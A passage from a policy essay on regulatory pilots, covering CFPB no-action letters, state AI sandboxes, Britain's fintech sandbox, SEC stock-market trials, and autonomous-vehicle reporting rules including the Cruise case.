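By the time of its 2020 application, Upstart had released nine major versions of the model in six years. Relman Colfax, the outside monitor, had not finished analysing one version when Upstart replaced it. An AI developer would face the same choice if a verifier had to approve every update, and a developer that updates often would have more reason to leave.

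The Bureau, again under new leadership, had already called the schemes "ineffective" in May 2022 and complained that some participants had publicly claimed benefits it had expressly not given them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB scraps No Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox programs* (2022). It let both policies lapse that September, so the pilot stalled on the question of how to treat AI lending models. The CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022) gives the official reasons: the policies had not encouraged innovation that benefits consumers, and they fell short on transparency and public participation. It cites no data from any participant.

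In January 2025 the Bureau tried again with new policies, which included terms meant to prevent firms from using a letter for competitive advantage. It withdrew them on 12 May, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The acting director wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", as PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports.

| Policy | What the firm received | What the firm had to accept | Result |
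|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A revocable statement of staff intentions | A long application and data on consumers | One letter in nearly three years |
| 2019 | A commitment from the Bureau, with no expiry by default | Reports of material changes and problems | 10 letters or similar orders, including sandbox orders |
| 2025 | A two-year commitment from the Bureau | A public application, rivals invited to apply, no advertising of the letter | Withdrawn after four months |

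A firm applying under the 2025 policy would have borne the burden of going first, while its competitors received the same protection. The policy could easily have attracted no applicants, but it did not last long enough to tell.

A letter is also worth less now that the Bureau brings fewer enforcement actions. It issued 27 in 2024 but only one in 2025 under acting director Russ Vought, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From heavy hand to light touch*. If the risk to the firm in the earlier example fell roughly in proportion, the promise would be worth about $20,000 instead of $500,000. In a June 2026 talk, Elie Greenbaum, a senior adviser to the Bureau's director, called the Bureau's enforcement agenda "robust" and said it was considering how to supervise financial firms' use of AI. Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of the talk, *CFPB Policy Update* (2026), reports a preference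 for formal rules and does not mention any plan to bring the letters back.

### The limits of a one-state permission

At least ten states have financial sandboxes. Arizona opened the first in 2018, under its attorney general. A company could test a financial product for two years without the usual state licence, normally on no more than 10,000 customers.

A state can waive only its own rules. A firm in Arizona's sandbox remained subject to federal law and needed permission from any other state where it wanted to do business. The CFPB (2025) acknowledged that its letters could never bind states or private plaintiffs. To get relief from both federal and state rules, a lender would have needed a federal letter and a waiver from every state where it operated, and customers could still have sued.

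This makes a state sandbox most attractive to small firms that want to start cheaply and to firms whose business is local. A company that wants to operate nationally will need licences in other states anyway, so skipping one saves it little.

The limits on size and time also restrict what a regulator can learn. If 10,000 customers use a product and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test of that size is large enough to detect common problems such as billing errors, but not rare disasters. Two years is too short to observe all of a three-year loan. Such a sandbox can show whether a product works and whether people want it. The state would also need to follow customers of similar licensed firms to find out whether the waived licence had been protecting anyone.

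### Sandboxes for AI

States have now extended sandboxes to AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists Utah, Texas and Delaware as having adopted frameworks and Connecticut as planning one.

Utah created an AI policy office in 2024 and let it sign agreements that relax state rules for a company while the company tests a product. An agreement might reduce penalties, for example, or give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty applies. Because the office negotiates each agreement, it can ask for information suited to the product.

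Utah also comes closest to having a finding that changed a rule. The office studied mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. But the law passed less than a year after the sandbox legislation took effect, so the legislature can't have relied on the results of a full-length trial, since the agreements were meant to last up to 12 months. This kind of study also depends on talking to companies and clinicians, which the office could have done without relaxing any rules.

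Texas has a more formal scheme, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, during which the state will not punish it for breaking the rules that the agreement waives. The company must report every quarter on the system's performance, how it is reducing risks, and what users think of it. The department in charge reports to the legislature each year, so test data can inform changes in the law, which the CFPB's letters had no process for. However, a company that uses the full 36 months can't finish before 2029, and the law does not require a comparison with companies outside the sandbox.

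Connecticut is moving more slowly. Its 2026 law directs the state's economic development commissioner to draw up a plan for a sandbox and make recommendations by 1 January 2028. The commissioner must also consider whether states could recognise each other's sandboxes, which would address the main weakness of Arizona's model. The same law sets new rules for companion chatbots, hiring software and other systems, which take effect between October 2026 and January 2028. This timing may help with recruitment, because companies will already have rules they might want relief from by the time a sandbox could open.

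A waiver is worth little in a state with few AI rules, so such a state would have to attract companies with something else, such as the benefit in litigation that verification programmes offer developers.

### Do sandboxes put consumers at risk?

Consumer groups and some state attorneys general opposed the CFPB's 2019 policy. They argued that the Bureau's job was to protect consumers and that promoting innovation fell outside its "core mission". They warned that a 60-day deadline would lead to hasty reviews, and that the Bureau could promise not to act against a product that looked fair at first but turned out to be abusive once many people had used it. They also wanted recipients to submit data on how their products affected consumers.

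The Bureau replied that Congress had told it to support innovation as well. A letter covered only the product as the firm had described it, and the Bureau could terminate the letter if the product caused harm. Industry groups and some other attorneys general backed the policy. The community bankers' association (ICBA) was still defending it when the Bureau let it expire in 2022. ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022) described it as a safe harbour for testing products.

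The Upstart record favours the defenders on direct harm. Upstart had been offering loans since 2014, so the letter did not expose borrowers to a new product. Upstart gave the Bureau quarterly reports and later advance notice of model changes, and its lending arguably received more federal scrutiny with the letter than without it. Borrowers could still sue. Nobody has shown that the Bureau would have brought a discrimination case against Upstart without the letter.

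There is much better support for the worry that a regulator becomes a promoter. When the first letter arrived, Upstart's chief executive said in a statement published by Future Nexus that it "validates" alternative underwriting. The Bureau later published Upstart's own simulations, warning that it had not replicated them and was not endorsing the company. Upstart then advertised the 27% figure as "According to the CFPB". The Bureau also found evidence that Payactiv's marketing misrepresented its order as an endorsement. The 2016 policy required applicants to promise not to claim the Bureau's approval. In 2019 the Bureau dropped that requirement to simplify applications and put a disclaimer in the letters instead.

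The commercial value of this publicity is hard to measure. The Bureau noted in 2025 that Upstart became a leader in its market after its first letter, although other companies had similar models, and that it went public within weeks of its second. This suggests the letters helped, but Upstart may have grown because it had a good product, and the Bureau had no similar company without a letter to compare it with.

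The promotional role also affected the evidence. An agency that wants more applicants has a reason to ask less of them, and in 2019 the Bureau refused to require routine data on consumer impact, even though consumer groups had asked for it. The ban on advertising in the 2025 policy would have dealt with the misleading publicity, but the agency would still have had a conflict of interest because it both recruits participants and judges the results. Connecticut has given the planning to the official responsible for attracting business to the state, so it would be wise to have somebody else judge the trials' results.

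## Comparison groups: the British fintech sandbox and two US stock market trials

Nobody could tell how much of Upstart's growth came from its no-action letter. Any pilot that relies on volunteers has this problem, which can make its results misleading.

Suppose 100 young financial technology (fintech) firms are trying to raise money this year. Half are strong and have a 60% chance of succeeding, and half are weak and have a 20% chance. A regulator opens a sandbox that does nothing for a firm's chances. It wants firms that are ready to test a product, so it admits 20 of the strong ones, and on average 12 of them (60%) raise money. Outside the sandbox, an average of 18 of the 30 remaining strong firms and 10 of the 50 weak ones raise money, which is 28 out of 80 (35%). The gap of 25 percentage points is entirely a selection effect, though it could be mistaken for a benefit of the sandbox.

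Random assignment removes this bias. If the regulator draws the 20 firms by lot from all 100, it gets 10 strong and 10 weak ones on average. Eight of them raise money, or 40%, the same share as among the 80 firms outside. A lottery balances the groups even on qualities that nobody has recorded. But with groups this small, a gap of 20 percentage points could still easily arise by chance.

When a lottery is impossible, researchers can use matching, which compares each participant with an outsider of similar size, age and past funding. If those records show which firms are strong, they will compare strong participants with strong outsiders and find 60% in both groups. The bias remains if strength depends on something no database contains, such as the founder's judgement.

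Researchers can also compare firms that enter the sandbox at different times. If ten firms enter in January and ten in July, researchers can compare the two batches over the first half of the year, when only the January firms are in the sandbox. The regulator chose both batches, so both should be strong. The comparison is still misleading if firms tend to apply just as they are about to grow quickly.

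### Britain's sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, set out its plans for the first regulatory sandbox in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) and opened it to applications in June 2016.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five admission criteria. A firm had to carry out or support financial business in the UK, offer a genuine innovation, show an identifiable benefit to consumers, need the sandbox for its test, and be ready to start. The FCA ran two cohorts a year, each with a six-month test period, and gave every firm a case officer. It could also waive rules, give individual guidance or promise not to take enforcement action. It most often used a restricted authorisation, a licence limited to the volume of business in the firm's test plan.

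FinTech Weekly's *Is it still playtime in the sandbox?* reports that 69 firms applied to the first cohort and 24 met the criteria. Over the first two cohorts, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had begun or finished testing by October 2017. The other nine could not test, some because they failed to secure a partner they needed.

The FCA saw early signs of success. Three-quarters of the first cohort completed testing, around 90% of those firms were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% of them had received investment during or after the test. These percentages describe 18 firms, so 40% is only seven or eight. The FCA did not compare these firms with the 96 applicants it had turned away. It had selected firms for being ready to test, so most of them could be expected to finish.

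Some trials inside the sandbox had better comparison groups than the sandbox itself. One large firm worked with a fintech company on a savings tool, and customers who used it saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers. This result is evidence about the tool, but it provides little evidence about whether the sandbox helped.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, made a much more serious attempt to measure the sandbox's effect. They compared firms that had already entered with firms in later cohorts, and participants with similar firms that never took part. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms. For example, a firm with a 10% chance in a given quarter would now have a 15% chance. Participants were also more likely to survive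 and to file patents.

The researchers think the sandbox helped because it gave investors information about the firms and reduced regulatory costs. In support of this, their VoxEU article, *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, reports that the effect was larger for smaller and younger firms, which investors usually know least about.

I would expect some selection effect to remain.

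Firms choose when to apply, and probably do so when their products are nearly ready, which is also a good time to look for investors. When the FCA judged whether a firm was innovative and ready to test, it may also have picked up on qualities that matching could not account for.

The sandbox may also have affected the comparison firms. If investors moved their money from outsiders to sandbox firms, the outsiders did worse because of the sandbox, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit. If outsiders gained from the sandbox, the comparison understates it. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence that benefits spread beyond the participants. A modest benefit to participants therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

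### What the firms gained and what the FCA learned

Even if the 15% figure is exactly right, it shows only that participation helped firms raise money. That was one of the FCA's aims. The FCA has a specific mandate to promote effective competition (McKee and Troullinou, 2022, *Innovation*), and helping new firms find capital serves that mandate. But a firm can attract investors whether or not its customers need the protection of the rules that its sandbox licence relaxed.

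The FCA did learn that banks were refusing accounts to sandbox firms, especially those that handled payments or used distributed ledgers (the shared databases behind digital currencies), and that some firms could not run their tests as planned. It also learned that start-ups wanting to underwrite insurance often couldn't meet the entry requirements for insurers, even for a small test. Their alternative was to work as intermediaries for an established insurer.

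The insurance problem raises the question of whether a firm with a few hundred test customers should have to meet the same entry requirements as a full insurer. A regulator could settle that, but the FCA's review names no rule that changed as a result. In the review, the FCA invites such firms to talk to staff before they apply and promises to use what it has learned in policymaking. On this evidence, the FCA gained little usable regulatory knowledge in the first year, though it did get useful leads.

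To find out whether lighter authorisation is safe, the FCA would have needed to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of fully authorised firms. Its safeguards would have complicated the comparison. It had qualified advisers check the advice from most automated advice services, and it made many firms that sent money through digital currencies guarantee refunds. These precautions were sensible, but with them in place the tests could not show how customers would fare without them.

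### Regulation SHO: lifting a rule for every third stock

The SEC has run trials designed to help it decide on a rule. The first concerned short selling, in which a trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Many people blamed the crash of 1929 on "bear raids", in which short sellers drive down a price to frighten other shareholders into selling. In 1938 the SEC adopted a "tick test", which allowed short sales only above the last trade price, or at that price if the most recent price change had been upward. Nasdaq introduced a similar test in 1994.

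In 2004 the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, which let it suspend these price tests for selected stocks. The SEC said in advance that it might abolish the tests for some or all stocks, replace them with a uniform test, or leave them unchanged.

The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), by the agency's staff economists, describes how stocks were assigned to the trial. The SEC took the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the value of the American stock market, sorted the stocks by exchange and then by trading volume, and picked every third one for the pilot. This worked much like a lottery, because no company could control its exact rank. The trial began on 2 May 2005 with 943 pilot stocks and 1,890 control stocks. The groups were well matched on short selling, the behaviour that mattered most. Before the trial, short sales made up 24.4% of trading in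 the pilot stocks listed on the New York and American exchanges and 24.3% in their controls.

Over the next six months, that share rose to 26.3% in the pilot stocks and fell to 24.2% in the controls. The tick test had therefore been restricting short selling. Removing it left fewer shares on offer at the best quoted price but did not clearly change what investors paid to trade. Prices of smaller stocks became somewhat more volatile within the day.

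The economists also looked for bear raids. A raid should make a price drop sharply and then bounce back, so if the tests had been preventing raids, this pattern should have become more common in the pilot stocks. It did over five-minute periods, but sudden rises that quickly reversed also became more common, and their frequency increased at least as much. Short sellers have no reason to cause such rises. The economists found no meaningful difference between the groups over thirty-minute periods.

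Outsiders could check the work because nine markets published their short-selling data every month. Four outside research teams completed studies of the pilot before the SEC proposed its rule or during the comment period. According to an SEC (2006) speech, nine of the 12 outside experts at a public meeting on the results supported removing the tests, and the other three gave no direct opinion.

The SEC extended the pilot's end date from April 2006 to August 2007, saying it wanted to avoid reimposing the tests on the pilot stocks while it analysed the data and considered a new rule. The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) abolished the price tests for all stocks, a decision the pilot's evidence helped settle about three years after the SEC authorised the pilot.

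### What the short-selling trial missed

The New York Stock Exchange supported the repeal but warned that the market had not fallen unusually fast or far during the pilot. The data therefore could not show what unrestricted short selling would do in a crash. The SEC had one study of Nasdaq stocks during the falling market of 2000 and 2001, which found no significant difference in short selling between stocks with and without a price test. The SEC declined to add a "circuit breaker" that would restrict short selling after a steep fall.

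The SEC's economists also raised the concern that manipulators might have behaved well during the pilot because they expected closer scrutiny. A trial of this kind has no good way to rule that out.

Repeal also had effects that the pilot had not shown. *Unshackling Short Sellers*, a study of the repeal, found that short selling increased markedly even in stocks that had already been exempt for two years. The study suggests this happened because some strategies involve selling many stocks at once, which became easier when none of those stocks had a price test. If so, the pilot could not have measured this effect, because it exempted only a third of the market.

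*Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation* (McCaffrey, 2010) describes how the financial crisis reopened the argument. Some critics blamed the repeal for the collapse in share prices, but there were no longer any control stocks to test the claim. In February 2010 the SEC brought back a limited restriction, which applies when a stock falls by 10% in a day and lasts through the following day. The pilot had provided good evidence about ordinary markets, and the new rule dealt with conditions the pilot had not covered.

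### The Tick Size Pilot: wider price steps for small companies

The second trial tested an idea for helping small companies. American exchanges finished moving to one-cent price steps, or "ticks", in 2001. The usual tick had once been 12.5 cents. Some people believed the smaller ticks had cut the profits of market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a stock. They thought this left less money for research on small companies and discouraged companies from going public. In 2012, Congress told the SEC to study the matter.

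The SEC wrote in *Joint Industry Plans Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015) that it wanted a test because wider steps might bring significant benefits but could also cost investors money. The trial started in October 2016 and ran for two years.

Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018), which the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator commissioned, describes the pilot's design. The pilot covered 2,399 stocks of companies worth $3 billion or less. The organisers sorted the stocks by company size, share price and trading volume, then drew at random from each category to form three test groups of 400. The rest served as controls. Each test group after the first faced the previous group's restrictions plus one more, so that researchers could separate the effects.

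| Group | Rule | Shares available at the best price | Gap between best buying and selling prices | Market makers' profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One-cent steps | +25% | +1% | +9% |
| 1 | Quotes in five-cent steps | +335% | +14% | +45% |
| 2 | Quotes and most trades in five-cent steps | +369% | +14% | +17% |
| 3 | As group 2, with limits on matching public prices off-exchange | +471% | +24% | +38% |

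The averages combine stocks whose spreads moved in opposite directions. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and it is a cost to investors. In group 1, it nearly tripled for stocks where it had been very tight, because a gap of one or two cents now had to be at least five. For stocks where it had been around ten cents or more, it fell by 17%, compared with 2% in the control group. Rindi and Werner (2017) found in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* that the wider steps raised costs for investors who placed small orders for immediate execution.

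Market makers earned more, but the wider steps did not attract more of them. Their average number per stock rose by about 3% in groups 1 and 2, the same as in the control group, and fell in group 3. The pilot was also poorly suited to testing whether more companies would go public. The SEC had assigned stocks that were already listed, so a private company deciding whether to list was not in any group. Such a company would also have known that the wider steps might last only two years.

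The SEC let the pilot expire in the autumn of 2018, and the test stocks went back to one-cent price steps. The head of its trading division had favoured this outcome since April, before the exchanges' assessment was finished. The results were a good reason not to apply five-cent steps to every small company, but they did not settle whether such steps would suit stocks that trade rarely and have wide spreads.

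### When a regulator can randomise

Stock markets are unusually easy to experiment on. The SEC had thousands of stocks to divide between test and comparison groups, exchanges already recorded every trade, and many effects appeared within minutes. A regulator of an emerging technology may have only a handful of companies. It can sometimes randomise something more numerous, such as product applications, inspection dates or customers, but the trial then answers a different question. For example, randomising customers within one company can show whether its product is safe for them, but not whether companies with good safety procedures make safer products.

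Trials need very large samples to measure changes in rare harms. If a new procedure cut the share of products with a serious fault from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If it cut the rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, each group would need about 235,000. For a catastrophe that might happen once a decade, a randomised trial can't show whether a procedure works, so the regulator has to rely on things it can observe more often, such as near misses or deliberately planted faults.

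Spillovers can bias the results of a trial of any size. If inspectors find a security flaw at one company and its rivals fix the same flaw, the inspections will look less useful than they are. A regulator can reduce this problem by assigning whole cities or markets instead of individual companies, but then has fewer units to compare.

Randomisation can also seem unfair, because it treats similar companies differently. Few people will object to a lottery when a pilot has fewer places than qualified applicants, since it is at least as fair as any other way of choosing. Randomisation is harder to justify when the trial imposes a burden. The Regulation SHO pilot mostly relieved traders of a restriction, but the Tick Size Pilot made trading more expensive for investors in many of the test stocks, and some of those stocks lost value when it began. The exchanges that defeated the SEC's Transaction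 Fee Pilot also objected to unequal burdens. If everyone will eventually have to follow a new procedure, the regulator can randomise the order in which they start, which provides a temporary comparison group without permanently exempting anyone.

### Are such trials too slow and expensive?

The Tick Size Pilot ended more than six years after Congress asked for a study, and critics thought it a waste. Greenwich Associates' *Lessons We Can Learn from the Failure of the Tick Size Pilot* (2018) cites estimates that it cost investors between $350 million and $900 million, and says the industry probably spent hundreds of millions more on reprogramming its systems. *Tick Size Pilot* (2018), by the trading technology vendor Pragma, estimates the cost to investors at more than $300 million. Much of what investors lost went to market makers, so it was not a loss to the economy as a whole.

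Themis Trading, a brokerage, replied on its blog that the trial was not a failure because it had given researchers two years of data. A stronger defence is that adopting the rule without a trial could have cost investors more. If wider steps on 1,200 stocks cost investors $300 million over two years, the same steps on all 2,399 eligible stocks would have cost them roughly $300 million every year. On those figures, the pilot saved investors more than it cost them if it prevented even a few years of a bad rule. The 2012 law had already allowed the SEC to impose wider steps on many young companies without a trial, and the idea was popular in Congress. The critics are right, however, if the SEC would never have adopted the rule anyway.

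The complaint about delay is weaker for the short selling pilot, which took about three years to resolve a question that had been open for decades. The SEC had proposed suspending the tick test in 1976 but withdrew the proposal in 1980 after warnings about volatility.

Companies can also use a trial to delay a rule they dislike. Citadel Securities' *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (April 2026) asked the agency to run a new pilot before adopting smaller price steps broadly. The company is a large market maker, and smaller steps can reduce what market makers earn on each trade. The pilot may still be a good idea, but the SEC would need to set an end date and state which results would lead it to adopt the smaller steps broadly.

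The Tick Size Pilot could probably have been cheaper. Rindi and Werner had a draft of their findings by May 2017, eight months after the start, and the trial continued for another 16 months. Continuing had some value because traders were still adapting. The number of market makers in group 3 fell at first and took about four months to recover. But an interim review could have removed the stocks with tight spreads, where the harm was already clear, and kept those that seemed to benefit in the trial.

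## What is measured and who must report it: autonomous vehicle testing

The SEC could run its trials on records that stock exchanges already kept, but a regulator that lets companies test driverless cars on public roads has to decide which events must be reported and by whom. California counted the times a car's self-driving system disengaged or a human took over, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes.

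### California's count of takeovers

California's legislature allowed road testing in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first testing rules in 2014. A company needs one permit to test with a driver in the seat, another to test without a driver, and a deployment permit to run a commercial service. In June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, according to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

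For more than a decade, companies with testing permits had to report each year how far they drove and how often the autonomous mode "disengaged". Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a deactivation counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

This seems a sensible measure because a car that needs fewer takeovers is probably closer to driving alone, and takeovers, unlike deaths, happen often enough to measure. But the second half of the definition depends on judgement. If a test driver takes over because a cyclist wobbles, the company can replay the scene in a simulator, conclude that the car would have handled it, and leave the takeover out of its report. Another company might report the same takeover, and both could be honest.

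Even the California DMV described the rule inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the definition in the regulations is narrower. If the DMV was unsure what to count, the companies probably were too.

Test conditions and instructions to drivers also affected the figures. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets and tells its drivers to take over only when a collision looks imminent might report one disengagement every 10,000 miles. Another that tests in downtown San Francisco at rush hour and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt might report one every 500 miles. The second company's figure would be 20 times worse, even though its testing is more careful and its car may be better.

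A company could therefore improve its figure by driving easier miles, classifying more takeovers as routine, or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

When the DMV released the final year of figures, in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), it itself warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and driving under a deployment permit. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but the reports did not cover its commercial driverless taxi service, whose cars the public used most.

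The DMV originally planned to expand disengagement reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, called the wider data requirements "overly broad" and burdensome. Carmakers had an interest in reporting less, but they were right that this measure was weak. The DMV later abolished the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

### What California counts now

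The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. It gave companies 120 days to prepare for most of the new reports, so the data could start to arrive in late August at the earliest.

| Measure | What a company must report | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver's takeover in response to a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | A takeover when nothing has malfunctioned but the car has made a bad decision |
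| Immobilizations | A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it | A car that blocks the lane for a while and then drives on by itself |
| Hard braking, during testing only | A loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Hard braking on slower city streets |
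| Crashes | The same reports that the company sends to NHTSA | Near misses |
| Distance | Miles driven in autonomous mode | How difficult those miles were |

These measures are a clear improvement. A computer can find hard braking in a car's logs without anyone judging whether it was necessary. The mileage reports let the DMV work out rates. Most of the new duties also continue after a company moves from testing to commercial service.

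Some definitions are still unclear. "System failure" plainly covers a broken sensor, but less clearly covers a car that misjudges a gap in traffic while all its sensors are working. Yet a test driver's takeover in that situation may be the most informative kind.

The definition of immobilization has a similar gap. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The Assembly also says that the cars ultimately completed their trips. If a car moved off without a human driving it, the stop would not count as an immobilization, however much traffic it held up.

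The DMV limited the braking reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and because it did not want to make harmless manoeuvres look dangerous. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022, so the concern about collisions is reasonable. But the reports leave out braking on slower streets, where these cars encounter many pedestrians. A company could also improve its figures by making its cars brake more gently, even when they need to brake hard to avoid hitting someone. The DMV dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each braking event, though it can ask about particular incidents.

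Police officers can now give a company a "notice of noncompliance" when its car breaks a traffic law. The company has to pass the notice on to the DMV, usually within 72 hours. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not find out if a company fails to report. The rules also specify no penalty for the violation itself. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a big company, and that what matters is what happens after the violation.

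### Voluntary and compulsory reporting to the federal government

NHTSA first tried voluntary disclosure. In June 2020 it launched AV TEST, a public website where companies and states could post information about road tests. Nine companies and eight states joined at the start. Residents could learn from the site that driverless cars were being tested nearby, but companies chose what to post and did not have to disclose crashes.

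A year later, NHTSA made crash reporting mandatory for named companies. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 covered both automated driving systems and driver assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. NHTSA already had the legal power to demand these reports, so it did not face the lack of authority that had hampered the FDA's software pilot. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

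A crash must be reported if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, a crash would be left out of the data if the system returned control to the driver just before impact.

NHTSA has changed the order several times. The 2023 version revised the definition of "engaged" and gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). The current version, in force since June 2025, removed the one-day deadline for the worst crashes. Companies now have five days to report any crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. For fully automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed.

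Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. Since June 2025, they no longer have to report most crashes in which another vehicle hits their car and causes damage of $1,000 or less. This saves work on minor bumps, but a fall in reported crashes after that date could come from the new threshold rather than from safer driving.

The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the order covered 106 companies. The agency was seeking a three-year renewal of its approval to collect this information and planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported continued reporting and called mandatory reporting "essential".

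NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and it works best when a single report leads to an investigation. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA found that the car's diagnostic software could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The software had shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. A tally of disengagements would have counted the shutdown without identifying the defect.

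The order is much less useful for comparing companies, because it does not collect mileage. The California paper counts 927 reported crashes of autonomous vehicles over 12 months. Most of the crashes reported since 2021 happened in California, but so did much of the driving, and the crash reports alone can't show whether the cars there were more dangerous than those in Texas.

Commenters asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage and near misses and to require independent verification of the reports. The agency refused, mainly because these changes would add work and verification would delay the reports. It said it could request mileage in an investigation and already checked police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for unreported crashes. Those checks are more likely to reveal a crash than a near miss, which leaves no damage and may have no witnesses outside the company.

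In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a third approach, a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles called the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (AV STEP). Companies that joined would accept additional reporting duties and an independent assessment of their safety processes, and could gain a route to exemptions from federal vehicle standards. The possible exemptions would give companies a better reason to join than AV TEST did, and reporting would be compulsory for participants. But the program would still collect no information from companies that stayed out.

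AV STEP has not become a rule, and federal work has moved towards requirements for the cars themselves. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess automated driving. It would begin by seeking public comment and is meant to lead to objective, repeatable tests. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the government was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

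### The Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed it to run a commercial service at all hours. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. Under its rules, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder sanction. It instead negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet.

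On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged them about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded instead that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. It also concluded that employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. In both accounts, Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging, which was the most important fact.

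The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024.

Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It also paid $112,500 to the utilities commission. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing the permits did far more damage.

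The case shows why a pilot needs both a duty to report and the power to stop operations. Another driver caused the first collision, and Cruise might have argued that its car was not to blame. The reporting duty made Cruise's omission punishable regardless of who was at fault. But NHTSA could not withdraw Cruise's operating permits because it had not issued them. Only the state could use the information to take the driverless cars off California's roads immediately.

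A regulator can also find the power to shut down a service too drastic to use. In August the DMV faced a series of troubling incidents but was reluctant to shut the whole service down. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or hours, keep its cars off the road in certain weather, or require a human in the car. The DMV can therefore respond to a pattern of small failures without waiting for a serious injury.

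Milder sanctions may also produce more honest reports. A company that could lose its permit by admitting a fault has a strong incentive to hide it. The regulator can weaken that incentive by responding moderately to disclosed faults and reserving the harshest penalties for concealment. The regulator still needs another source of information, such as police reports or direct access to the car's logs, or it may never catch the concealment.

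### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Deaths are the harm that people care about most, but they are too rare for most pilots to measure. The reason is simple arithmetic.

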